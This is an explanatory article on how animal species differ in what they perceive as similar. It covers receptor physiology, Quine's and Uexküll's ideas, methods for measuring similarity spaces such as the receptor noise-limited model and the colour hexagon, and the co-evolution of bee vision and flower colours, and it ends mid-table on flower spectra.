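# How animal species differ in what they perceive as similar

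## What a similarity space is and why species might differ

Animal species differ in which things they treat as alike. Biologists study these differences by working out what an animal's eyes, ears or nose can detect. Psychologists train animals to choose between stimuli and record which ones the animals confuse. The results also matter to philosophers, who have long argued over whether similarity is a fact about the world or about the perceiver.

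Two red flowers that look the same to a human can look different to a bee. Most red flowers pollinated by bees also reflect ultraviolet light, which humans cannot see, while red flowers pollinated by birds often absorb it (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025, *Bees, flowers and UV*). Bees see ultraviolet well and red badly, so to a bee the first kind of flower has a colour with no human name, which biologists call "bee-UV", and the second kind is "bee-black". The difference probably matters to the plants, because bees usually take nectar or pollen from bird-pollinated flowers without pollinating them, and a red that looks black to bees may keep some of them away.

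Ultraviolet is one component of a bee's colour vision, alongside blue and green, and Lunau and colleagues warn against concluding that bees read it as a private signal. The well-known "UV bull's eye" on many flowers is a patch that *absorbs* ultraviolet. The two red flowers are different colours to a bee, as orange and black are to a human.

A similarity space is a map of stimuli for one perceiver. Each stimulus is a point, and two points are closer together the harder the perceiver finds it to tell them apart, or the more readily it treats them alike. The two red flowers are almost on top of each other in the human map and far apart in the bee's, so whether two things are similar depends on the perceiver. Experimenters measure telling things apart and treating them alike differently, because an animal may be able to tell two things apart and still respond to both in the same way.

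### Why receptors discard information

A receptor type is a class of sensory cell with its own range of sensitivity. Most human eyes have three types of cone, the cells for daylight colour vision. Honeybees also have three colour receptor types, but their sensitivity is shifted towards shorter wavelengths.

A single light receptor responds only to how much light it catches. Wavelength affects the chance that the cell absorbs a photon, but once the cell has absorbed it, the photon's wavelength leaves no trace in the response. For receptor type *i*, everything about a light boils down to one number:

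*qᵢ = ∫ I(λ) Sᵢ(λ) dλ*

Here *I(λ)* is the amount of light at wavelength λ and *Sᵢ(λ)* is the receptor's sensitivity there.

An animal might have only one receptor type, A, which absorbs 50% of photons at 500 nanometres and 25% at 550. A would absorb 50 photons from a flash of 100 photons at 500 nanometres, and also 50 from a flash of 200 at 550, so the two flashes would be identical to the animal, even after training. If the animal also had receptor type B, which absorbs 10% at 500 nanometres and 40% at 550, B would absorb 10 photons from the first flash and 80 from the second. The animal could then tell the flashes apart by comparing A with B.

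Animals with two or three receptor types still confuse many physically different lights, because lights that excite every receptor type equally look the same. A computer screen depends on this when it mixes red and green light to match a pure yellow. If the spectrum between 400 and 700 nanometres is divided into 30 narrow bands, a light can be described by 30 numbers, one for the intensity in each band. Three receptor types reduce these to three numbers, which leaves 27 independent ways to alter the light without changing any receptor's response, as long as no band's intensity falls below zero. A fourth receptor type reduces the 27 to 26, so some lights that match with three types can be told apart with four.

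Biologists call an animal a dichromat, trichromat or tetrachromat if its colour vision compares two, three or four receptor types. Some animals have other receptor types in their eyes that aren't counted because they play no part in colour vision. An extra receptor type helps separate two colours only if the nervous system compares its response with those of the others.

Humans and bees both have three types of color receptor, but each can distinguish some surfaces that look the same to the other. A petal that reflects only ultraviolet and a petal that reflects nothing both look black to a human, but a bee can tell them apart. Two petals that differ only in how much deep red they reflect look different to a human but may match, or nearly match, for a bee. Counting receptor types therefore doesn't show which of the two species makes finer distinctions. Such a ranking may work within one lineage,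 because an animal that gains a receptor type and keeps the rest loses none of its old distinctions at the receptors.

### Quine on why learning needs a sense of similarity

An animal's receptors determine which stimuli it cannot tell apart. Among the stimuli it can tell apart, some seem more alike to it than others. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1969) argued in *Natural Kinds* that nothing could learn without such a sense of similarity already in place.

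Suppose a trainer rewards an animal for responding to a red circle, and the animal then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The reward alone can't explain this preference, because it followed only the red circle, and one stimulus can't settle which others count as similar to it. If all stimuli were equally alike to the animal, the new habit would spread to all of them or to none. Animals can learn to see new similarities, but only if they already space stimuli by similarity in some way, so at least part of that spacing must be innate. Quine added that experimenters can map the spacing in humans and other animals through conditioning, by training a response to one stimulus and seeing which others also bring it out.

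Quine doubted that logic could supply the spacing by defining similar things as those that share many properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that this definition works only if there are far fewer properties than sets of things. If any set counts as a property, every pair of things shares equally many. For example, four objects form 16 possible sets, and any two of the objects are together in exactly four of them. To rank pairs by similarity, you first have to decide which properties matter, and the innate spacing was supposed to explain that decision.

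The argument so far shows that a learner needs *some* spacing, but not that the spacing fits the world. Drawing on Darwin, Quine wrote that insofar as our sense of similarity fits the regularities of nature, it is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection" (reprinted in the blog post *Quine on evolving similarity*, 2012). He also wrote that creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind" (listed on the quotation site Quotewise).

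The blogger who reprinted the passage thought Quine was roughly right, but that we inherit dispositions to form similarity measures rather than the measures themselves. This seems like a good amendment because it lets early experience shape an animal's similarity space without implying that the animal starts as a blank learner. A disposition still has to favour some similarity measures over others.

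Philosophers usually explain what it would mean for a spacing to fit the world in terms of natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world and so support reliable predictions about new members. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts dogs and water with "round and green things", a class that includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. You can predict a lot about something from knowing that it is a dog, but nothing further from knowing that it is round and green.

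By this standard, our own innate sense of similarity has mixed results. Things of the same colour look strikingly alike to humans but have no deep scientific similarity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Quine. *Simple Colours* (2009) opens with Quine's dictum that colour is "king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles". A tomato and a fire engine, for example, share a colour but little else. Colour is still a decent guide to whether a tomato is ripe, and that may have been enough for natural selection. Quine thought that mature sciences replace the innate sense of similarity with more specific measures, as when zoologists compare animals by how recently they shared an ancestor rather than by how alike they look.

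Natural selection gives us reason to expect that an animal's similarity space fits, to some extent, the things it has to predict. Different animals have to predict different things, and Quine's argument does not settle whether their similarity spaces should end up alike.

### Uexküll's tick

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) had already built a theory around the differences between animals. He used the German word *Umwelt*, which usually means "environment", for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. The best-known example is a tick, described in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 2010), the English translation of a German book published in 1934.

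After mating, the female tick climbs to the tip of a branch. She has no eyes and finds her way up by sensing light through her skin. She may then wait for a very long time. Uexküll reports that an institute in Rostock kept unfed ticks alive for eighteen years. When a mammal passes underneath, butyric acid from its skin glands makes her let go. If she lands on hair, the contact makes her run about, and the warmth of a bare patch of skin makes her bore in. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and must climb back up. She doesn't seem to taste what she drinks, since in experiments ticks bored through an artificial membrane and sucked up any liquid of the right temperature.

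Each cue leads to an action, and the action brings on the next cue, which cancels the one before. Uexküll called this loop a functional cycle. A mammal's body produces hundreds of stimuli, but the tick responds only to the smell, the touch of hair and the warmth. Uexküll argued that such a poor environment makes the tick's actions reliable, and that for the tick "certainty is more important than riches".

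A dog and a person should seem more or less the same to this tick, and a warm membrane stretched over liquid should seem similar to both. Few humans would judge the three to be so alike.

Uexküll's account of the tick is now partly out of date. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, showed that two species of tick can locate a human from several metres away by radiant heat. They sense it with a pit in a foreleg organ that also detects odours and carbon dioxide. Butyric acid is also a less straightforward signal than Uexküll described. *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller's Structure in Ixodidae Tick* (2025) lists it among strong tick *repellents*, but calls for more replications at other concentrations. Different species and doses may explain some of the conflict. These findings are compatible with the idea that a tick perceives only a small part of its surroundings,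 but they suggest that the list of cues has to come from experiments, and that a simple account of an animal's world can leave out a whole sense.

Researchers disagree about how much the idea of an Umwelt commits them to. Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, separates two uses of the word. In the modest use, an Umwelt is the subset of physical properties that an animal's body allows it to perceive and act on. In the stronger use, which Feiten thinks was the heart of Uexküll's project, it is a world of experience that each individual constructs for itself. Uexküll wrote in both ways. He described the animal's environment as "only a piece cut out of its surroundings", which assumes that wider surroundings exist. But he also blamed a comfortable illusion on the belief that all living beings share a single world.

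Comparing species requires only the modest use, in which perception is selective and tied to action. This is compatible with the existence of a common world. If anything, the experiments depend on one, because the experimenter has to show the same flower to the human and the bee.

### Local tuning and shared structure

Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, describes how Uexküll rejected Darwin's account of adaptation and explained the fit between animals and their surroundings by comparing nature to a musical composition, with predator and prey as counterpoint. Explaining that fit by natural selection instead gives a view that can be called local tuning, in which selection fits a species' similarity space to the tasks of its own niche. On this view, the tick treats mammals as similar because she needs to do the same thing to all of them.

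The tick can also illustrate the shared structure view, on which different perceivers come to group things alike because the same world constrains them all. Her cues work only because skin glands, hair and warm blood occur together in the same animals. Butyric acid would be useless to her if it didn't predict a warm meal. Von Uexküll also wrote that the qualities of an object are connected through the object's structure. Some philosophers take natural kinds to be clusters of properties that keep occurring together because something in the world holds them together. A perceiver with quite different senses could detect the same cluster through other properties. The shared structure view needs selection (or learning) as much as local tuning does, but the two views disagree about what selection and learning respond to.

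The views differ over which species should agree. If local tuning is right, close relatives with different ways of life should group things differently, and an animal's boundaries should fall where the best response changes, even if little else changes there. If shared structure is right, animals with different tasks and even different senses should agree on the more prominent groupings, so objects that sound alike to an echolocating bat should tend to look alike to a monkey. Many possible results fit both views. If two fruit-eating species both separate ripe fruit from unripe, that is weak evidence either way, because the fruits do differ and both species need to tell them apart.

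The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes pluralists who think the world contains more natural kinds than human categories could ever capture. If they are right, two species might sort the things in a meadow differently and both pick out real kinds. A difference between species would then count only against the stronger claim that there is one best way to sort things.

A difference between species does not show that each is tuned to its own environment. Other possible explanations include inheritance and physical limits. A species may have inherited its receptors from ancestors in a habitat it left long ago, and if all its relatives share the trait however they live, ancestry may be enough to explain it. Physics also limits what a sense can detect. A bat cannot detect colour from echoes, however useful that might be, and a 50-kilohertz sound has a wavelength of about 7 millimetres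 in air, which makes much finer detail hard to recover.

The last reason is that receptors and the neurons behind them use energy and take up space. In a retina of fixed size, for example, a fourth type of cone leaves less room for the other three. This could also count as selection, but it makes a different prediction about which stimuli an animal confuses. Under local tuning, an animal confuses two stimuli because they call for the same response, whereas limits on energy and space may lead it to confuse stimuli that it would benefit from telling apart if doing so took no extra energy or space.

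## How an animal's similarity space is measured

Animals can't say how alike two colours look, as people can, so experimenters have to infer similarity from an animal's choices, mistakes and response times. These measures don't always give the same result.

### Discrimination thresholds

The most direct approach is to find the smallest difference an animal can respond to. The experimenter rewards the animal for choosing one of two colours, then makes the colours more and more alike until the animal is only guessing. Guessing gives 50% correct choices, and researchers usually place the threshold at the difference where the animal is right 75% of the time (Kelber, Vorobyev and Osorio, 2003, *Animal colour vision*). The 75% figure is a convention, and *Colour vision and background adaptation in a passerine bird, the zebra finch* (Lind, 2016) used 66.7%, which a bird making 30 choices would reach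 by guessing less than 5% of the time.

The experimenter also has to stop the animal from succeeding by brightness alone. In *Colour discrimination thresholds vary throughout colour space in a reef fish* (2022), Green, Guevara and colleagues trained triggerfish to find the odd-coloured dot in a printed pattern, similar to those used to test people for colour blindness. The other dots shared one colour but varied in brightness, so looking for an unusually light or dark dot didn't help. A piece of squid lay under the odd-coloured dot. When the researchers hid the squid under a random dot instead, the fish found it in only 3 of 48 trials, so they were mostly relying on sight rather than smell.

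Thresholds work well for measuring small differences but are nearly useless for comparing large ones. An animal that never confuses red with orange or with blue scores 100% on both pairs, so the scores don't show whether it sees red as closer to orange than to blue.

### Generalization and matching to sample

Generalization tests can measure larger differences. The experimenter trains an animal to respond to one stimulus, then presents others without a reward and counts the responses to each. Quine thought this kind of conditioning experiment could map an animal's sense of similarity.

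An animal usually responds less as the test stimulus gets further from the trained one, but how steeply its responses fall depends on the units. Suppose a pigeon trained on a light of 550 nanometres responds equally often to 540 and 570. A difference of 10 nanometres on one side then matters as much to the pigeon as 20 on the other, so wavelength is a poor scale of similarity. In 1965, the psychologist Roger Shepard took five overlapping response curves and stretched or squeezed the wavelength scale until their shapes matched as closely as possible. Distances on the new scale reflect how similar the lights seem to the animal. The figures in Donald Blough's chapter *The Perception of Similarity* illustrate this method.

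A pigeon that pecks at a new colour may have failed to notice the change, or it may have noticed and pecked anyway. Matching to sample reduces this ambiguity because each trial has a right answer. In *How dolphins see the world*, Tomonaga, Uwano and Saito (2014) used it with three bottlenose dolphins at an aquarium in Nagoya. A trainer held up a shape made of plastic tubing, the dolphin touched it with its snout, and the trainer took it away and held up two shapes. The dolphin got fish for touching the one it had just seen. There were nine shapes, which made 36 pairs. The researchers treated two shapes as more alike the more often a dolphin chose wrongly between them.

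Some errors in matching tasks may come from memory, because the sample is out of sight when the dolphin chooses. The dolphins also needed about 3,000 practice trials with objects such as plastic bottles before the experiment could start.

### From confusions to a map

Researchers record an animal's errors in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the animal chose each stimulus when another was correct. They can then use multidimensional scaling to turn the table into a map in which the pairs of stimuli the animal confuses most are closest together.

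The pattern of an animal's confusions indicates how many dimensions the map needs. If the animal often confuses stimulus A with B and B with C, but rarely A with C, the three fit on a line with B in the middle. If it confuses all three pairs equally often, they fit on a flat map as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but not on a line, because three points on a line can't all be the same distance apart. Four equally confusable stimuli need a third dimension.

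With more stimuli, a computer starts from a rough arrangement and checks whether the pairs furthest apart on the map are also the ones the animal confuses least. It then moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch, which statisticians call stress. Adding dimensions makes a good fit easier, so researchers stop when the improvement becomes small. They then have to work out what each dimension represents by looking at what changes from one side of the map to the other.

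Pigeons were early subjects. Schneider's *Multidimensional scaling of color difference in the pigeon* appeared in 1972. Blough's *Pigeon Perception of Letters of the Alphabet* (1982) mapped the similarities among letters from the errors of three pigeons that had to tell each letter from all the others. Tomonaga and colleagues report that the pigeon data correlated with human data at 0.68.

When an animal makes few errors, researchers can measure similarity from its response times instead. Blough (1988), in *Quantitative relations between visual search speed and target-distractor similarity*, had pigeons peck the one different form in an array of 32, because they should take longer to find it if it resembled the rest. In one set, the forms differed in the width of a U and the size of a block, and the scaling produced a map with those two dimensions. This is a good check on the method, because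 the scaling used only the pigeons' response times.

In *Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees* (1987), Backhaus, Menzel and Kreißl combined generalization with scaling. They trained a honeybee to find sugar water on one of twelve coloured discs, then showed it all twelve without sugar for three minutes and counted its approaches to each. If a bee trained on disc 1 went to disc 2 more often than to disc 3, they took disc 2 to be more similar to disc 1, and used the strength of the preference to estimate how much more similar. They repeated this with other bees until they had trained bees on every disc. Showing the bees only two discs at a time would have taken 660 different tests instead of twelve.

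Two dimensions were enough to account for the bees' choices, and they corresponded to hue and saturation (how far a colour is from grey). Brightness played no part, although bees can detect it. When they fly spontaneously towards lights, they distinguish two that differ in intensity by only 13.5%. A similarity space therefore describes how a species responds in a particular task, and the one measured from feeding bees leaves out a difference that bees respond to in another situation.

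Backhaus and colleagues also found that the total difference between two colours was the sum of their differences in hue and saturation, just as walking distances add up along a grid of streets. The exact geometry is less certain than the number of dimensions. Kelber and colleagues point out that rules closer to straight-line distance fit bees' colour thresholds almost as well.

Differences between tasks make it hard to compare species. Tomonaga and colleagues gave seven chimpanzees a touchscreen version of the dolphins' matching task and asked twenty people to rate how similar the shapes looked. All three species tended to treat the circle as similar to the D-shape and the U as similar to the H, but only the chimpanzees grouped the X with the U and H. Across pairs of shapes, the similarity measures correlated at 0.67 between dolphins and chimpanzees, 0.47 between chimpanzees and humans,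 and 0.38 between dolphins and humans.

The broad resemblance between species seems more secure than any of the differences. Humans appeared to be the odd ones out, but this could be because only they gave ratings and they saw the shapes 30–40% smaller. The individual dolphins' results correlated with each other at only 0.40 to 0.52, so a fair amount of the disagreement between species could be noise.

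Even within one species, the number of dimensions found also depends on how researchers collect and analyze responses. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two teams that showed people the same emotional videos. One team concluded that the feelings varied along 27 dimensions and the other found three, largely because they asked for different kinds of answers and had different rules for when to stop adding dimensions.

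### The receptor noise-limited model

These experiments can take months, and many species are hard to train, so some researchers instead predict from an animal's eye which colours it can tell apart. The most popular method is the receptor noise-limited model, which Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio published in 1998.

Receptor signals fluctuate randomly, so an animal can tell two colours apart only if their signals differ by enough to stand out from this noise. The model assumes that receptor noise sets the limit and that later stages of vision add nothing important to it. This is plausible because turning light into nerve signals uses a lot of energy. If the brain didn't use the receptors' precision, selection should have favoured receptors that were less precise and used less energy. The model also assumes that the animal compares receptor types with one another and ignores overall brightness.

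For a trichromat, Kelber and colleagues give the colour distance ΔS as:

*(ΔS)² = [e₁²(Δf₃ − Δf₂)² + e₂²(Δf₃ − Δf₁)² + e₃²(Δf₁ − Δf₂)²] / [(e₁e₂)² + (e₁e₃)² + (e₂e₃)²]*

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are the receptor types sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. *Δf₁* is the difference between the two colours in the signal of type 1, and likewise for the others. The signal is usually the natural logarithm of the amount of light the receptor type catches, so *Δf₁* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two catches. *e₁* is the standard deviation of the noise in type 1's signal, on the same scale. A ΔS of 1 is the predicted threshold.

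An eye with more receptors of a given type has less noise in that type's signal, because it can average across those receptors. Gawryszewski's *RNLthres*, a manual page for software that runs the model, gives the noise as *e = ν/√η*, where *ν* is the noise of a single receptor relative to its signal and *η* is the relative abundance of that type.

Suppose a viewer's short-wavelength receptor is sensitive to ultraviolet, and two petals differ only in how much light they give that receptor. One gives it about 22% more than the other, a difference of 0.2 log units. Then *Δf₁* is 0.2, and *Δf₂* and *Δf₃* are 0. If the noise is 0.05 in all three channels, the top of the formula is 0.05² × (0 + 0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.0002. The bottom is 3 × 0.05⁴, or 0.00001875. Dividing gives about 10.7, and the square root is about 3.3. This is more than three times the threshold, so the viewer should easily tell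 the petals apart.

A viewer with only the other two receptor types needs the formula for a dichromat:

*(ΔS)² = (Δf₃ − Δf₂)² / (e₂² + e₃²)*

This gives 0, however low the receptor noise is. For the trichromat, ΔS would also be 0 if one petal gave all three receptor types 22% more light, because the formula contains only differences between receptor types. If ultraviolet receptors were half as common as each of the others, their noise would rise to about 0.07 and the original ΔS of 3.3 would fall to about 2.5.

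The model has worked well for colours close to grey. Kelber and colleagues report that it fits the thresholds of birds, mammals and insects in good light, and that noise measured in honeybee receptors predicted the smallest difference bees could detect. The model often fails for vertebrates in dim light, probably because they then use brightness as well.

### What the model leaves out

Kelber and colleagues warn that ΔS does not measure how similar two colours look to an animal that can always tell them apart. For example, an animal should easily distinguish two colours with a ΔS of 15, and also two with a ΔS of 30. Generalization or scaling experiments are needed to find out whether it treats the second pair as twice as different, or even as more different at all.

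The predicted thresholds can also be wrong. The triggerfish that Green and colleagues trained were predicted to have a threshold of 1 for every colour, but their measured thresholds ranged from 0.7 for a teal close to grey to 5.8 for a strong green. Changing the assumed noise didn't remove the pattern. In one blue direction, the fish never reached the threshold. Human vision is uneven too, and the standard colour charts designed to make equal distances equally visible to people don't fully succeed.

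Lind found a different problem with the model when testing zebra finches. The birds had to choose the redder of two discs, and their thresholds were about five times higher on a green background than on a reddish one. In the logarithmic version of the model, adaptation to the background changes a receptor's signals for both discs by the same amount. The difference between the signals stays the same, so the model predicts the same threshold on every background. The finches also needed 2.5 to 3 times as much contrast to detect a single disc on a grey background as to tell two discs apart.

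Mitchell, Phelan and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet vision in anemonefish improves colour discrimination*, measured how far a colour must be from grey for anemonefish to tell them apart. Eleven fish learned to peck one coloured light spot among 37 greys of varying intensity for food, on a display that could produce ultraviolet as well as visible colours. The researchers measured how far from grey the coloured spot had to be for a fish to find it half the time. They tested nine series of colours, each leading away from grey in a different direction.

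The threshold was a ΔS of 0.4 for a mixture of violet and green, 0.8 for ultraviolet, ultraviolet-blue and orange, and 0.9 for ultraviolet-red. It was 1.0 for red, 1.2 for green, 1.5 for blue and 1.6 for purple. Colours at the same predicted distance from grey were therefore not equally easy to find. Those with added ultraviolet were generally the easiest, although orange and red had similar thresholds without it.

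Mitchell and colleagues had no direct measurements of the noise in the fish's cones, so they chose values that brought the thresholds as close as possible to 1 overall. The model can therefore be tested only by how the thresholds differ between colours, not by their average. Violet-green and purple lie in roughly opposite directions from grey. The formula squares the differences, so reversing the sign of every *Δf* leaves ΔS unchanged. Receptor noise therefore can't explain why the threshold for one of these colours was four times the threshold for the other.

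Something later in the visual system or in the fish's behaviour must be responsible. Activity in the ultraviolet cones might suppress noise further along, or the fish might pay more attention to ultraviolet, which probably makes their own markings and the plankton they eat stand out. The second explanation would fit the local tuning view, but nobody has shown that the fish's way of life caused the difference. An aversion to blue and purple seems unlikely to be the cause, because the fish were no slower to peck these colours and didn't avoid the strongest versions.

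### Stimuli made for human eyes

Mitchell and colleagues needed a special display because ordinary screens produce no useful ultraviolet. Screens also mix colours to suit human cones, so a mixture that matches a real petal for a person may not match it for a bird. Printed colours can instead introduce unwanted ultraviolet differences. Two papers that look the same grey to an experimenter could differ in ultraviolet as much as the petals in the worked example, and the experimenter would see no reason for an animal to respond to them differently.

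Colours that are evenly spaced for people can also mislead an experimenter, because they may not be evenly spaced for another animal. Suppose a bird is tested with ten colours between blue and green that are evenly spaced for people. If the step between the fifth and sixth is twice as large for the bird's receptors, the bird will tell those two apart more easily than other neighbouring pairs. The experimenter might then conclude that the bird divides blue from green at that point, when the cause is the uneven spacing. Spacing the colours by ΔS helps, but the triggerfish results suggest that it won't always make the steps equal.

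Weisman and Spetch argue in *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects* that researchers can't assume birds see a picture as people do, and need evidence that the birds connect it with the object it shows. A pigeon that sorts photographs of trees correctly may be using patches of colour that have little to do with how it recognizes a real tree.

Biologists often have to rely on a space inferred from an animal's receptors, such as the colour hexagon for bees, because nobody has tested the animal's behaviour. Sometimes they infer the receptors from genes for light-sensitive proteins. Hemingson, Cowman and Bellwood (2024), in *Analysing biological colour patterns from digital images*, caution that an animal with such a gene may not have receptors containing the protein, and that behavioural tests must confirm inferences from either receptors or genes.

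A receptor-based space is most reliable when it predicts that an animal can't tell two stimuli apart, because the brain can't distinguish lights that produce the same response in every receptor. If the receptors respond differently, the animal might still ignore the difference, as the feeding bees ignored brightness.

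## Bees and the colours of flowers

Honeybees live on nectar and pollen, and their colour vision is very good at telling flowers apart. Most of the evidence now suggests that this is because flowers evolved colours to suit the vision bees already had. Biologists long assumed, because bees distinguish flowers so well, that their colour vision had evolved for that purpose, which would make it a clear case of local tuning.

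### How honeybees see colour

The honeybee's three receptor types are most sensitive at 344, 436 and 544 nanometres, in the ultraviolet, blue and green. Their ranges overlap, and near 390 nanometres a slightly longer wavelength lowers the ultraviolet receptor's response and raises the blue receptor's, so the balance between them shifts quickly. The same happens between the blue and green receptors near 490 nanometres. Bees notice the smallest differences in wavelength in these two regions, as Reser, Wijesekara Witharanage and colleagues (2012) explain in *Honeybees (Apis mellifera) Learn Color Discriminations via Differential Conditioning*. They are relatively poor at telling wavelengths apart between 425 and 475 nanometres, around the peak of the blue receptor.

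Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel (2014), in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*, give 4.5 nanometres as the smallest difference in wavelength that bees detected with 70% accuracy. They also review recordings from nerve cells in the visual areas of the bee's brain. Some cells respond in one direction to ultraviolet light and in the opposite direction to blue and green, while others respond in one direction to blue and in the opposite direction to ultraviolet and green. This is called opponent coding. Because the inputs subtract, the cell's response depends more on the balance between receptor types than on overall brightness.

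Bees use colour only at close range. A honeybee can see the colour of an object that spans at least 15 degrees of its view. It can detect objects that span only 5 degrees, but only if they differ from the background in how strongly they excite the green receptor. A bee can therefore see the colour of a 5-centimetre-wide flower from 19 centimetres away and detect the flower from about 50 centimetres (van der Kooi and Spaethe, 2025, *Flower colour contrast, 'spectral purity' and a red herring*). Two flowers of different colours that excite the green receptor equally should look alike to a bee until it is quite close.

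Whether bees treat two colours as the same also depends partly on whether they have had a reason to tell them apart. Reser and colleagues tested bees with two violet lights, one peaking at 414 nanometres and the other at 424. Bees that had seen only the rewarded light during training couldn't tell it from the other. Bees trained with both lights, with sugar at one and water or bitter quinine at the other, chose correctly about 80% of the time by the end of 50 trials.

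### The colour hexagon

Many researchers plot flowers on a map that Chittka (1992) introduced in *The colour hexagon*. The calculation starts with the amount of light that a receptor type catches from the petal, divided by the amount it catches from the background, which is usually green leaves. This ratio is *P*. Receptor responses level off in bright light, so the next step converts *P* into an excitation *E* between 0 and 1:

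*E = Pⁿ / (Pⁿ + 1)*

The exponent *n* depends on the species (Chittka and Menzel, 1992, *The evolutionary adaptation of flower colours and the insect pollinators' colour vision*). The example below uses *n* = 1. For the background, *P* is 1 and *E* is 0.5 in all three receptor types.

The three excitations then become arrows from a common centre, 120 degrees apart. The blue arrow points straight up, the green one down to the right and the ultraviolet one down to the left. If *U*, *B* and *G* are the three excitations, adding the arrows gives the flower's position:

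*x = (√3/2)(G − U)*

*y = B − (U + G)/2*

Suppose a red flower gives the ultraviolet receptor four times as much light as the leaves do, and the other two receptors a quarter as much. Then *U* is 4/5, or 0.8, while *B* and *G* are 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. This makes *x* about −0.52 and *y* −0.3, so the flower is 0.6 from the centre, in the direction of ultraviolet. A second red flower absorbs ultraviolet and gives all three receptors a quarter as much light as the leaves do. Its excitations are all 0.2, so *x* and *y* are both 0, the same point as the leaves, and a bee could pick it out only by its darkness.

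Whitney, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Birds Perceive More Intraspecific Color Variation in Bird-Pollinated Than Bee-Pollinated Flowers*, use 0.11 as the colour distance that bees usually can't detect without special training. The colours of the two red flowers are more than five times that distance apart.

Each axis of the hexagon represents a difference between the responses of receptor types, as in opponent coding. Chittka showed that the hexagon gives the signal of any opponent mechanism whose weights for the three receptors add up to zero, so biologists can use it without knowing exactly which opponent cells a bee has.

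The hexagon is convenient, but it isn't the most accurate model of bee vision. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues report that it failed to predict how sensitive bees are to different wavelengths. Because *E* levels off, it also predicted that bees would do worse with very strongly contrasting colours, but in experiments they didn't. The receptor noise-limited model predicted both results better.

### Sharp steps in flower spectra

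Chittka and Menzel analysed how much light 180 flowers from Israel reflected at each wavelength. The main visitors to these plants are Hymenoptera, the insect order that includes bees, wasps and ants. A typical petal reflects little light in one part of the spectrum and much more in the next, with a sharp step between them. If the step falls between the sensitivity peaks of two receptor types, one type catches a lot of light and the other very little, which makes a vivid colour. The steps clustered near 400, 500 and 600 nanometres. The first two are close to the wavelengths that bees discriminate best.

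Chittka and Menzel then calculated which three receptor types would spread these flowers furthest apart in the hexagon. When they varied all three peaks freely in steps of 20 nanometres, the best set was 320, 440 and 560 nanometres. A set at 340, 430 and 540 nanometres, which is typical of Hymenoptera, scored 97% as well. They also replaced the flowers with 200 coloured filters and cards, varied one receptor type at a time, and found no best position, so the first result seems to depend on the flowers.

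Bees have no red receptor, so the steps near 600 nanometres are no use to them. Most of these steps occur in flowers that look pink or purple to humans, and they may be a side effect of common pigments that reflect both blue and red light.

The match between bees' colour receptors and flower colours would look much the same whether bees had adapted to flowers or flowers to bees. If flowers evolved to be vivid to bees, a search for the receptors that best tell flowers apart should find the bee's own. Chittka and Menzel left open the question of which had adapted.

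### Which adapted to which

Biologists can estimate what a bee's ancestors saw by comparing its living relatives. Chittka used this method to argue that flowers adapted to bee vision and not the other way round, as Discover's *The Eyes of Bees* reported.

Briscoe and Chittka (2001), in *The Evolution of Color Vision in Insects*, point out that a nocturnal hawkmoth, a freshwater bug and a beach-dwelling crustacean all have ultraviolet, blue and green receptors very similar to those of bees. Because these animals live so differently, inheritance is the simplest explanation for the similarity. Briscoe and Chittka conclude that the ancestor of all winged insects probably had these receptors in the Devonian period, which ended about 360 million years ago. Flowers first appear in the fossil record more than 200 million years later.

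The receptors also vary little among the bee's closer relatives. In *The spectral input systems of hymenopteran insects and their receptor-based colour vision*, Peitsch, Fietz and colleagues (1992) recorded from receptor cells in 43 species of Hymenoptera, and most had sensitivity peaks close to the honeybee's. The similarity seems to extend beyond the eye. In *Opponent colour coding is a universal strategy to evaluate the photoreceptor inputs*, Chittka, Beier and colleagues (1992) tested the colour choices of nine species and described opponent coding as universal in the group.

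Insect colour receptors can change as species evolve. A cockroach, some ants and a predator called an owlfly have no blue receptor, although their ways of life have little in common. Red receptors have evolved several times. One beetle has a receptor that peaks at 630 nanometres, and beetles in its family prefer to collect pollen from red flowers that absorb ultraviolet, so its eyes may have adapted to flowers. Briscoe and Chittka warn against assuming that every such difference is an adaptation, because chance and ancestry also matter. But the variety makes it unlikely that bees kept their receptors because no others were possible.

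A better explanation may be that the old set of receptors already worked well. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues describe it as general-purpose colour vision because its three sensitivity peaks are spread evenly across the spectrum. More than 1,000 flower spectra filled only part of the range of colours that bees can distinguish.

This evidence mostly concerns receptors, so selection may still have changed how bees use the receptors' signals. Honeybees with no experience of flowers prefer colours near 410 nanometres and can learn a violet colour from a single reward.

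### Rocks, leaves and bark

In *Ancient insect vision tuned for flight among rocks and plants*, Dorin, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tried to work out what insects looked at before there were flowers. They collected 507 samples along a 2,400-kilometre stretch of Australia: 346 of rocks and minerals, 65 of green leaves, and 96 of dead leaves, bark, wood and other dry plant matter. They measured each sample's spectrum and marked every point where reflectance changed by at least 5% within 50 nanometres.

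A computer then assembled 100,000 imaginary backgrounds. For each one, it picked 65 samples of each kind and drew from that pool 195 times, putting the sample back each time, so some backgrounds had more rock and others more leaf. Dorin and colleagues compared the steps in these backgrounds with those in Australian flowers.

| Surface | Smallest step counted | Main peaks in the distribution of steps |
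|---|---|---|
| Simulated backgrounds | 5% | 429 and 531 nm |
| Flowers pollinated only by insects (153 samples) | 20% | 404 and 513 nm |
| Flowers pollinated only by birds (68 samples) | 20% | 439 and 606 nm |

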